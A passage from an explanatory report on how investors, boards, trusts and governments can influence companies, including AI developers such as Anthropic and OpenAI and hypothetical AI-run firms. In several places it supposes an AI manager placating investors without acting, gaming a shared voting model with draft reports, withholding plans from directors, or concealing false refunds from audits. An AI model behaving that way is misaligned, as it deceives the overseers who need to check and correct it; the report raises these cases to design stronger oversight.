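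Critics object that proxy advisers with no money at stake have too much influence. In December 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to look into the advisers and asked the SEC to reconsider its rule on shareholder proposals. Glass Lewis had already said it would stop issuing a single standard set of recommendations from 2027. If fewer investors share the same research, each will have to pay for more of its own or vote with less information.

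### How stewardship codes work

Stewardship codes are meant to get investors to do monitoring that they have little financial reason to do. They set out principles for how institutional investors should monitor companies, talk to them and vote. Signing is usually voluntary. The pressure is supposed to come from the investors' clients, such as pension funds, which can compare signatories and move their money.

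Britain's Financial Reporting Council published the first national stewardship code in 2010, after a financial crisis in which shareholders had done little to restrain the banks. Under "comply or explain", an investor either followed each principle or gave a reason for not doing so. The weakness was that investors could comply by publishing a policy. A fund manager could state that it monitored companies closely and intervened where appropriate, without showing that it had ever contacted one.

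Sir John Kingman's official review of the Financial Reporting Council reached much the same conclusion in 2018. Kingman called the code well-intentioned but ineffective, and recommended that it focus on outcomes instead of policy statements. He wrote that if it remained "simply a driver of boilerplate reporting", the government should seriously consider abolishing it.

The 2020 version therefore changed the basis to "apply and explain". Signatories had to apply all the principles and report every year on what they had done and what came of it. The council assessed the reports and turned down 64 of the first 189 applicants. This is some evidence that the new code was more than a formality, but only about the quality of reports, not about companies.

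The current version, which took effect in January 2026, keeps "apply and explain" but reduces reporting. Signatories need to describe their policies only every four years, though they still report annually on activities and outcomes. The previous version defined stewardship as creating long-term value for clients and beneficiaries in a way that led to "sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society". The definition now refers to long-term sustainable value for clients and beneficiaries. Investors can still consider harm to other people, but the text gives less support than before to someone who wants a fund to act on a harm that is profitable.

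Japan adopted a "comply or explain" stewardship code in 2014 and revised it in June 2025. Japanese companies often can't tell who their investors are, because banks hold the shares on the investors' behalf. The revised code asks investors to tell a company, on request, how many of its shares they hold. It also encourages investors to approach companies together, which spreads the cost, as the twenty small shareholders did. The United States has no official code, although a group of large investors published its own principles in 2017. Official codes therefore affect American AI developers mainly through foreign shareholders.

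### What investors do behind the scenes

Shareholders also speak to companies in private, so public votes and speeches understate how much they say. In *Behind the Scenes* (2016), Joseph McCahery, Zacharias Sautner and Laura Starks surveyed 143 institutional investors, most of them very large. In the previous five years, 63% had held direct discussions with a company's managers, and 45% had spoken to directors without the managers present. Investors typically tried such discussions before selling their shares, so voice and exit worked together much as Hirschman would have expected.

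These are the investors' own accounts, and investors who do a lot of this are more likely to answer a survey about it. The survey also doesn't show what the companies did next. Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li came closer to showing this in *Active Ownership* (2015), which used one large investor's records of 2,152 approaches to 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009 on environmental, social and governance matters. About 18% of the approaches succeeded. The companies' share prices did unusually well in the year after a successful approach and were roughly unaffected by a failed one.

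An 18% success rate is respectable for something that takes a few meetings. But the investor chose which companies to approach and judged its own success, and companies presumably agreed most readily to things they didn't mind doing. Both studies concern ordinary companies, and neither measures the effect of a stewardship code. The investors who sign codes are quite possibly the ones who would have engaged anyway.

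Private talks between shareholders and companies also depend on public votes. In 2025 sponsors withdrew 132 environmental and social proposals by the end of June, often after a company had agreed to something. In 2026 they withdrew 54. Mishra attributes most of the fall to a drop in the number of proposals, but thinks companies are also less willing to negotiate when they expect low support. Companies have even less reason to negotiate when they know they can keep a proposal off the ballot.

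Large investors have asked companies for much the same things on AI in private statements as in shareholder proposals. One coalition on ethical AI represented investors with more than $8.5 trillion by February 2024. Many investors refer to international frameworks, such as the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Investors usually ask the board to take responsibility for AI, and the company to disclose how it uses AI and on what data, check for harm to people, and manage the risks. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has published similar expectations. Glass Lewis says shareholders also increasingly want to know how boards control the enormous sums being spent on data centres.

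All of this is reasonable, but a company could agree to nearly all of it without changing any of its products. Mishra records the worry that voluntary disclosure by companies produces window dressing. Kingman made the same complaint about investors.

### Where a code runs out

A stewardship code binds at most the investors in a company, not the company itself. For example, it can require a fund to explain how it voted at Alphabet, but it places no obligations on Alphabet. Even if every outside shareholder followed such a code perfectly, together they would have only 41.1% of Alphabet's votes.

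Outside shareholders can do little more than embarrass the company. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chair, won 85% of the total vote in 2026, but only an estimated 54% among outside shareholders. At most companies a result that close would cause some alarm. But Alphabet had nominated him again even after he won only 83% of the total vote the year before. The founders may care what outside shareholders think of the directors, but evidently not enough to replace him.

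Stewardship codes can do more at companies without a controlling shareholder. Suppose outsiders hold all the votes at an AI-run company. Holders of 35% of the votes already support a proposal for independent checks on its AI manager, and funds with another 20% vote with the board because nobody at the funds has read the proposal. A code that made those funds read it might well change the result. The value of a code therefore depends heavily on who owns the company, which the code doesn't change.

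A human chief executive has time to talk privately with only a limited number of investors. An AI manager could talk to all of them at once, agree warmly with each and do nothing, much as Claudius, the AI running Anthropic's office shop, did about its discounts. An AI manager could also easily grant requests for a report, because it could produce any amount of boilerplate.

### Letting AI vote

Investors can use AI too. In the opening example, monitoring cost the shareholder with 0.01% $10,000 and earned her $1,000. If an AI system could do the same work for $500, she would come out $500 ahead. She would still prefer someone else to do it, but the obstacle would be much smaller. Cheaper monitoring is probably the most promising way AI could strengthen shareholder voice.

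Large investors have begun using AI to help them vote their shares. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business said it would drop outside proxy advisers and use an in-house AI system to help it vote on American companies. Sadowsky (2026), a company director, is uneasy about such systems in *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance*. She argues that they move judgment into the choice of data and the weight given to each factor, where fewer people can see it. She imagines a system that confuses a company's chair with a namesake who was involved in a scandal elsewhere. Human analysts also mix people up, but here the board would learn of the mistake only from the result and would have no analyst to dispute it with.

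Few small investors have used the say they already have in shareholder votes. Some fund managers let investors choose a voting policy from a menu, but Matera reports that only 40,000 of 2 million eligible Vanguard investors did so in 2024. Matera also finds that AI has so far mainly benefited big funds, along with companies that use it to predict and resist shareholder campaigns.

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving every investor in a fund an AI representative. It would work in four steps:

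1. The fund asks each investor about her values, through questions or a longer interview.
2. A language model estimates the probability that she would support a given proposal.
3. The fund weights each estimate by how much she has invested and adds them up.
4. It then splits its votes in that proportion, or casts all of them with the majority.

Whoever chooses the method for combining investors' predicted views can decide how a fund votes. Suppose three investors own 40%, 35% and 25% of a fund, and the model estimates their chances of supporting a proposal at 90%, 40% and 40%. The weighted total is 0.36 + 0.14 + 0.10, or 60% in favour, so a fund that follows the majority votes for the proposal. But Fulay and colleagues also allow the fund to round each investor's chance to a yes or no first. Then only the first investor counts as a yes, support is 40%, and the same fund votes against.

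Nobody has yet shown that this works for shareholders. Fulay and colleagues cite studies in which language models predicted people's votes on policy statements well, and others in which models predicted majority groups better than minorities. Long interviews seem to reduce that bias, but an investor who won't choose from a menu may not sit through an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest testing the representatives against how investors really vote, which seems right. Their more ambitious idea is that a representative might eventually vote as its investor would if she had time to study the issue. That is harder to test because she never does study it, so there is no vote to compare with the representative's. They also worry that people would stop paying attention altogether.

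A bigger risk is that many investors will use the same few models to decide how to vote. Suppose 101 shareholders with equal stakes each have a 60% chance of judging a proposal correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all follow one model that is right 60% of the time, the majority will be too, even though every vote will be unanimous. Proxy advisers already create some of this problem, but at least ISS and Glass Lewis publish the policies behind their recommendations and sometimes disagree with each other.

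At an AI-run company, the manager might use the same model as the shareholders' AI representatives. The representatives could then share the manager's blind spots, as the AI supervisor in Anthropic's shop did. The manager could also test drafts of its annual report on the model until one won the model's vote, much as the sellers did with the shopping agent in Affonso's simulated market. And a fund could end up using an AI developer's model to decide how to vote its shares in that developer.

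Investors could protect themselves by using models from several developers and by having people independently check some of the company's claims. This would be worth doing, but hiring people is expensive, and an index fund manager who earned an extra $320 a year from the effort would be tempted to leave it to someone else.

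## Board seats and the right to appoint directors

A shareholder who wants to know how a company tests its AI models can ask the board for a report, and the board can refuse. A director can ask for the test results, because Section 220 of the Delaware Code entitles directors to inspect a company's records for any purpose reasonably related to their position.

Each director also has a vote on the board's decisions, including who should be chief executive. But these powers belong to the board as a group, so a single director can't give orders to staff, cancel a contract or stop the release of a product. A director who learns something alarming normally has to keep it confidential. Directors don't owe their duties to whoever chose them, so one who simply followed an investor's orders could be taken to court.

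How much a seat is worth depends mostly on how many of the other seats the same people can fill.

| Right | Information | Vote | Power to dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Board papers and meetings, though the board can often exclude observers from sensitive parts | None | None |
| Minority of the seats | The same as other directors | Yes, but a united majority always wins | Only with other directors' help |
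| Right to appoint a majority | Whatever the appointed directors can lawfully pass on | Through the appointed directors | Yes, if those directors agree |

Microsoft became an observer on OpenAI's board after the crisis of November 2023 and gave up the position in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the two companies' relationship. It could hear the board's discussions, but its influence over OpenAI came mainly from the money and computing power it provided.

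Directors in a minority can at least ask awkward questions and try to win over colleagues. The hedge fund Engine No. 1 put three directors on ExxonMobil's board of twelve, and they needed four allies to carry a vote.

The right to appoint a majority is much stronger, because its holder can replace directors who perform badly. Its influence on a particular decision is still indirect, since the holder has to choose directors before knowing what they will have to decide, and then rely on their judgment.

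### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic, an AI developer run by people, divides the right to appoint directors in an unusually complex way. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of shares.

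| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F (a single share) | A company that belongs to seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
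| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | The same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | A vote on certain limited matters |

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google owned 13.4%, according to Zinner, but neither can vote on ordinary matters. If Amazon sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally turn into Class A shares, so the buyer gets votes that Amazon never had. Amazon can therefore give others a voice in Anthropic by leaving, but the new voters can't outvote the founders as long as the founders keep their special share.

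The founders' power doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the seven founders each have about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of those shares. They could give away 98% and still control the general vote, and issuing more shares to the public wouldn't dilute their 50.1% of that vote.

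The trust has places for five trustees, who are not supposed to have a financial interest in Anthropic. Four were in office at the listing: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote. If they also choose directors by majority, three trustees and four founders are enough to fill every board seat.

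### Who wins when they disagree

Suppose Anthropic has built a model that some people think is too dangerous to release. Public shareholders propose a delay and the founders oppose it. The proposal fails, even if every other shareholder with a vote supports it. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they couldn't change the result of a vote or a director's election "regardless of how they vote".

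If the trust wants the delay, the founders' 50.1% doesn't help them, because the board makes this decision and each director has one vote. The four directors elected by the trust can outvote the other three, so they can order a delay and dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, if he won't carry it out. The founders could still keep him on the board by electing him to one of their three seats.

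The trustees can't order the delay themselves. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss edition of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic stated in its filing that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust's power to stop a decision therefore seems to depend on the directors it elects, who have to agree with the trustees and with one another.

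The right to appoint a majority of directors gives a majority on the board only if enough of those seats are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists who held each seat in early October 2026. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for several months before the listing, the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to appoint, and Amodei could have cast the deciding vote in a dispute over a model.

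Under Delaware law, a merger normally requires approval from the board and then from shareholders with a majority of the votes. The trust's directors could block a sale of Anthropic in the board vote, and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote, but neither group could force a sale on the other.

The founders may also disagree. Any four of the seven decide how to cast their special share's votes, so a 4–3 split still delivers the full 50.1% to one side. If one founder abstains or leaves, the remaining six could split evenly, and the founders' share would then follow the Class A vote. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a delay, 60% of the founders' share is also cast for it, and the delay passes. This is the main situation in which the public can decide something, although the founders' own Class A shares still count towards the result.

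The founders' share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Class A holders would then control the general vote and three of the seven seats. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, they couldn't replace those three directors at once, because the board would switch to three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. The trust would keep its majority throughout.

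### Who can change or remove the trust

Published accounts differ on whether anyone can override the trust, mainly because they describe different documents, some of which changed when Anthropic went public.

By default, Delaware law protects a special share quite well. A company can amend its charter only if the board proposes the change and shareholders with a majority of the votes approve it. If the change would harm the rights of one class of shares, that class also votes separately. The trust holds the only Class T share, so it could block such a change. The charter in force before the listing was stricter. As loops found, Anthropic could convert the trust's share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. The charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust.

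The separate agreement that created the trust gives shareholders a way around the trustees. When Anthropic announced the arrangement in 2023, in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it expected the trustees to agree on most changes with the board or the other shareholders. But because the trust was an experiment, Anthropic included "failsafe" provisions that let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power over the board.

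The listing gave employees a part in this. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) reported in September that employees' special shares would break ties on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, concludes that employees have a more important role than breaking ties, because they and the founders can together overrule the trust.

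Put together, these accounts support the following answer:

- The trustees can agree to change the trust with the board or the other shareholders.
- The founders and employees can overrule the trustees if they act together.
- The founders can't do it alone, since 50.1% of the general vote is a majority but not a large one.
- The public can't do it without the founders, and Amazon and Google have no general vote to contribute.

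None of these accounts gives the share of employees who would have to agree. The founders could probably win a bare majority, given how readily OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman in 2023, but if the threshold is 90%, a determined minority of safety researchers could protect the trust.

### The arguments over Anthropic's design

The best argument for the trust is that its members lose nothing when the company gives up a profitable but harmful product. In Broccardo and colleagues' model, the more of a company a shareholder owns, the more she must care about others before she will vote for a costly reform, so a trustee who owns none of it has to care only slightly. The founders also need to care only a little. Each owns about 1.4% of Anthropic, so if the harm is 100 and the reform costs 60, a *λ* of about 0.02 is enough. But the model doesn't take into account that this stake was worth some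 $20 billion at the offer price and is presumably most of a founder's wealth.

The design also prevents investors from forcing Anthropic to sell to a customer it has refused, or from replacing its leaders with people who would sell. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether one trusts the founders and trustees more than the stock market. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

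The listing slightly increased the founders' influence over the trust. The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. Stock exchange rules usually require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. It used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She can't veto a trustee, but she will know whom the trustees plan to appoint and can object.

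Mowshowitz has a different complaint, that the trust looks designed for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. The list of trustees supports this, since they are eminent people with experience in health, security, economics and physics, but none is known mainly for AI safety research. They may be well suited to judging whether a chief executive is honest, but they would depend on expert advice for the harder question of whether a model is safe to release.

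Outsiders also have few ways to hold anyone to the public purpose. Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how directors balance their duties only if together they own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, that means about 24,100 Anthropic shares. Someone harmed by an Anthropic model can't sue over that duty without shareholders' support, even though the directors are supposed to weigh her interests. She would have to rely on ordinary liability law.

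It is too early to tell whether the trust restrains Anthropic. The trust has chosen several directors, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. But their votes have not determined the outcome of any publicly known decision, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put the structure under growing pressure. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the share classes wouldn't stop Anthropic's staff from threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did.

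### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI kept the non-profit that lost that fight. In October 2025 it turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation and renamed the non-profit the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove every director. That gives it more formal power than Anthropic's trust, which chooses four of seven directors.

The foundation's right to appoint the company's directors matters less because the two boards share most of their members. A foundation director who thinks the company's board has made a reckless decision may have voted for that decision as a company director. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the arrangement better than earlier proposals, which would have left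 the non-profit mostly giving out grants.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the restructuring, because they supervise charities in the states where OpenAI operates and is incorporated. They agreed not to on several conditions. The foundation had to keep its power over the company's board. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors had to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors who didn't sit on the company's board.

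The first of these was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's safety committee. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. Christiano observes meetings of the company's board and can vote on who its directors should be, but he has no vote on what the company does. His appointment makes the foundation better informed and slightly more independent, but two directors can't remove anyone unless others join them.

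The foundation's safety committee has a more direct power. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, it can require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety standards. Anthropic's documents are less explicit on this point. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen a clear rule on who at Anthropic has the final say over releasing a dangerous model.

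At OpenAI, a group of employees assesses the risks of a new model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. That decision stands unless the committee overrules it. To stop a release, the committee's members would have to notice a problem in time and overrule a chief executive who has already survived one attempt to remove him. Aprill points out that OpenAI doesn't have to publish much, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee has ever come close to stopping one.

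### What worker-elected directors have changed

The boards at Anthropic and OpenAI are too new and too few to show whether it matters who appoints directors. Better evidence comes from ordinary German companies, where the law has long reserved seats for directors elected by employees. These directors sit on a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers but doesn't run the company day to day.

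Companies with worker directors tend to be larger and older than those without, so a simple comparison of the two groups would mislead. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining instead used a change in German law. Until August 1994, almost every German stock corporation had to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board. A reform then exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the rule for existing ones, so two similar companies founded a few months apart could have different boards for decades. Jäger and colleagues compared corporations founded before and after the reform. As a check, they made the same comparison for limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect.

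They found that worker directors had no effect on wages, even at companies with plenty of freedom to set pay, or on workers' share of company income. Owners didn't invest less for fear that workers would take the gains. If anything, companies with worker directors invested more. An earlier version of the paper also found that these companies outsourced less work. Worker directors may therefore have influenced some decisions other than pay.

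*Voice at Work*, by Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave employees the right to be represented on the boards of companies with at least 150 workers. Hirschman's theory suggests that workers with more voice should quit less, as Freeman and Medoff found for unions. In Finland, representation had no effect on voluntary departures and at most small benefits for pay, health and job security. Interviews and surveys suggested that representation mainly helped managers and workers share information and did little to give workers more power.

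Giving workers a larger share of the seats might do more. German companies with over 2,000 employees give workers half the seats on the supervisory board, although a chair chosen by shareholders can break ties. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid estimated in *Capital, Labour, and the Firm* (2004) that the stock market valued these companies 31% lower than companies where workers had a third of the seats. One possible explanation is that workers with half the seats could resist cuts that shareholders wanted. But companies with over 2,000 employees differ from smaller ones in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the studies of the reforms in Germany and Finland.

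These results suggest that adding one or two safety specialists to an AI developer's board would make the board better informed but rarely change its decisions. The comparison is inexact because worker directors want things that cost the company money, while a safety specialist may spot a risk that the other directors would also want to avoid. Worker directors also know the business from the inside and hear from colleagues every day. A director who represented the public would start with much less information and, in a company run by AI, would have few colleagues to ask.

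### When the chief executive asks AI for advice

Boards both advise and monitor chief executives. A chief executive has to tell the board what is going on to get useful advice, but *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, 2007) points out that the more she tells directors, the more easily they can see when to overrule or replace her.

Ferreira and Li (2026) model a chief executive who can get advice from AI instead of from her directors. She needs them less, so she tells them less, and they become worse at monitoring her.

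Suppose a chief executive values good advice on an expansion plan at 10. Telling the directors about the plan also makes them more likely to block it or dismiss her, and she counts that added risk as a loss of 6. She tells them, because she still gains 4. Then she gets an AI adviser that provides 8 of the 10 without her having to tell the board. The directors' advice now adds only 2, which is less than the 6 she would lose by telling them, so she keeps the plan from them until it is too late to stop. The board then knows less than before, even though nobody has taken away any of its power.

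Directors can use AI too, but in Ferreira and Li's model that repairs only part of the damage. A full repair would be difficult because software can't analyse a plan that the board has never heard about. In this example, the board's AI might even make matters worse. If it made directors better at spotting bad plans, the chief executive's expected loss from telling them about a plan might rise from 6 to 9, giving her another reason to keep quiet.

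This theory is about ordinary companies with human chief executives, and nobody has yet measured whether chief executives who use AI tell their boards less. Laws and board rules also require managers to disclose a good deal whether or not they want advice, so the effect should be largest for early plans and doubts, which managers are freer to keep to themselves.

The dilemma largely disappears in an AI-run company, but this does not necessarily help the board. An AI manager may have no use for directors' advice, so it gains nothing by confiding in them. It may also lose nothing by doing so, since it may have no career to protect. How much it tells the board then depends on its instructions and training. The directors could instruct it to report everything, but they would still need to check whether it had.

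### What a director can check when AI writes the reports

Directors of ordinary companies already have this problem in a milder form. In 2015, ice cream from the American company Blue Bell caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. According to a shareholder's lawsuit, managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, and its minutes recorded no discussion of the warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead, holding that directors must at least make a good-faith effort to set up a system for alerting them to such dangers.

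A board could try to meet that duty by asking its AI manager for a monthly safety report. But the same system would then be running the factory, deciding what counts as a problem and describing the results. Relying on these reports may also leave directors with less protection under Delaware law. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code shields directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees, board committees and carefully chosen experts. An AI manager isn't a person, so it doesn't fit any of the categories of people listed, though a court might accept its reports as company records. Directors who want to be safe therefore have a reason to get a human opinion too.

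Simple checks can catch a lot if the evidence comes from someone other than the AI manager being checked. Suppose the manager reports 10,000 refunds, and 1% of them never reached the customers. A director who picks 100 at random and asks the bank whether the money arrived has a 63% chance of finding at least one false refund. With 300, the chance is 95%. But if the manager chooses the sample or supplies the bank statements, it could hide all 100 false refunds. The check would also miss any payment the manager never recorded. To find those, the director would have to start from the bank's records or from customers and work back to the manager's list.

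A director's ordinary right to inspect records doesn't go that far, because the AI manager would keep the records. A company could add independent information rights to its charter or to an agreement with investors:

1. Directors could get statements directly from banks, major customers and suppliers.
2. They could speak privately to employees and former employees.
3. They could see a full log of the AI manager's actions, stored where it can't edit them.
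4. They could hire their own experts to test the model, with a budget that the manager doesn't control.

If the board of Andon Market had held the first of these rights, it could have learned quickly whether the shop had money coming in, but not whether Luna, the AI manager, was choosing sensible stock. Private conversations could have revealed that Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy. The log would have shown what Luna did and perhaps some of its stated reasons. Only outside tests could have shown how Luna might behave in a situation that hadn't come up yet, such as an offer from a customer who wanted something illegal.

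The right to see the log is also the one that directors would find hardest to use. An AI manager that made 50,000 decisions a day would log 1.5 million between monthly board meetings. Directors would have to search them with AI, preferably a different model from the manager's, and have people check a random sample of the decisions that the searching AI judged harmless.

Information rights are especially useful to minority directors, who can use them without winning a vote. One director out of seven can't stop a dangerous product by herself, but she may persuade the other six if she can show them a bank statement that contradicts the manager's report. Weak versions of these rights already exist at AI developers. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify its trust in advance of certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The notice gave the trust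 time to act through the directors it had elected.

But notice of a transfer doesn't tell anyone whether the model is safe. Anthropic's board has a committee on safety and risk, and in October 2026 its two members were Narasimhan, a drug company's chief executive, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the trust fills, so they don't owe their positions to the founders or to stock market investors. But Anthropic's own staff run most of the tests on its models. To challenge a result, the two directors would need experts who could rerun the test, and access to the model for long enough to do it.

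## Golden shares and government stakes

A government that wants a say in a company doesn't have to buy much of it. It can hold a golden share, usually a single share whose special powers don't depend on what it is worth. The company's charter normally sets out those powers, which can include:

- a veto over certain acts, such as selling a factory or moving the headquarters abroad
- the right to appoint one or more directors
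- access to information that other shareholders don't get

An ordinary stake gives an investor a claim on the profits and, usually, votes in proportion to its size, so an investor who wants more influence must buy more shares. Anthropic's trust elects four directors through a share that is a private counterpart of a golden share.

A veto is a narrow kind of voice. If an AI developer wants to sell its most capable model to a foreign government, someone with a veto over such sales can stop it. But if she wants the developer to spend more on safety tests, she can use her veto only to bargain.

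### Britain, the EU and China

Golden shares became well known in the 1980s, when the British government was selling state companies and didn't want rivals to buy them straight afterwards. It typically kept a special £1 share in each company. The company's rules might bar anyone from holding more than 15% of the ordinary shares, and the company couldn't change that limit without the government's consent.

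In two of the best-known tests of golden shares, ministers let the takeover happen. When BP bid for the oil company Britoil in 1987, the Treasury at first said it would use its share to keep control of the board. It let the bid proceed after BP made commitments about Britoil's future, including its base in Scotland, so the government won concessions without using a veto. The government's share in the car maker Jaguar protected the company only until ministers changed their minds. They gave up the share in 1989, more than a year before it was due to expire, and Ford bought the company.

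The EU's Court of Justice later ruled against many golden shares and similar special rights, mainly because they restricted the free movement of capital. An investor from another member state may hesitate to buy into a company if a minister can overrule its owners. A government could justify such a power on public interest grounds, such as secure energy supplies, but only if the power went no further than necessary and ministers had to follow clear criteria.

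In June 2002, France lost its case over the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because anyone who wanted more than a tenth of the company needed a minister's approval, and the rules didn't say on what grounds the minister could refuse. Belgium won its case over its gas networks on the same day. Its minister could object to the sale of pipelines and a few other strategic decisions, but had to do so within a short fixed period and give reasons, and a court could review the objection.

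Britain lost a case at the European Court of Justice in 2003 over its golden share in the airport company BAA, and Germany lost one in 2007 over a law that protected government influence at Volkswagen. The court only had to find that the rules might discourage investors, not that any had stayed away, so the rulings are weak evidence of how much investment golden shares deter in practice.

Chinese state funds take small stakes in internet companies. Slatton's *When the Government Gets Into Business* describes holdings of as little as 1% that come with a board seat and influence over major decisions. In 2021, for example, a state-backed firm bought 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and got the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

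Slatton's main example is Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who criticised China's financial regulators in 2020. The authorities then stopped the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. But they used ordinary regulatory powers, and the best-known state stake in an Alibaba subsidiary dates from 2023. It is hard to tell how much a 1% stake adds to the state's control when the state already licenses the company and censors what it publishes.

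### The golden share in US Steel

Golden shares are more common abroad than in the United States, as Hult (2025) notes in *With his ‘golden share’ in U.S. Steel, Trump turns to a mechanism*. In June 2025 President Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel, an ordinary manufacturer, for about $14 billion. In return the US government got one special share and a national security agreement. According to S&P Global (2025) and Spotlight PA (2025), US Steel needs the president's consent to do any of the following:

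- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name or reincorporate abroad
- move production or jobs out of the United States
- close or idle its plants, until June 2027 at Granite City in Illinois and June 2035 elsewhere
- cut or delay Nippon's promised investments, which S&P put at nearly $11 billion by 2028 and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put at $14 billion
- make major changes to where it gets raw materials and steel in the United States

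The president can also appoint one director. The share itself is worth next to nothing.

Most of these terms were less unusual than the share. David Plotinsky, a lawyer who once ran the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, told S&P Global that the government often asks foreign buyers for similar promises, including a director it approves. The rule for who holds the share's power stands out. PublicSource reports that Trump or his designee has that power while he is president, but that the Treasury and Commerce Departments have it under any other president.

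The clearest recorded use of the veto was a threat to use it. In early September 2025 US Steel told its 800 workers at Granite City that it would stop processing steel there in November but keep paying them. After Lutnick learned of the plan (Fortune, 2025), he told the company that Trump would invoke the golden share, according to the Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025), and on 19 September US Steel announced that it would keep the plant supplied "indefinitely". The company wouldn't discuss whether the White House had prompted the reversal, but the timing makes the White House's account believable.

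The case also shows how a company can dispute what a veto covers. Granite City had stopped making its own steel in 2023, and US Steel now planned to stop processing steel there without laying anyone off. The agreement forbids idling the plant, except temporarily. The United Steelworkers union accused the company of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments, while the company said it was complying fully.

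Trump didn't fill the government's seat on the board until two months later. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025), he appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, and named an under secretary, William Kimmitt, to exercise the veto for him. The threat over Granite City had worked without a government director on the board, because the company had announced its plan to hundreds of people.

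A veto can also create problems for its holder. In September 2026 US Steel was negotiating a new contract with the union, and Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026) reported that the agreement with the government complicated relations between the company and the union. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, wrote that the share put Trump in a difficult position. Workers who know that the president can forbid a closure will probably blame him if one happens.

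### The stake in Intel

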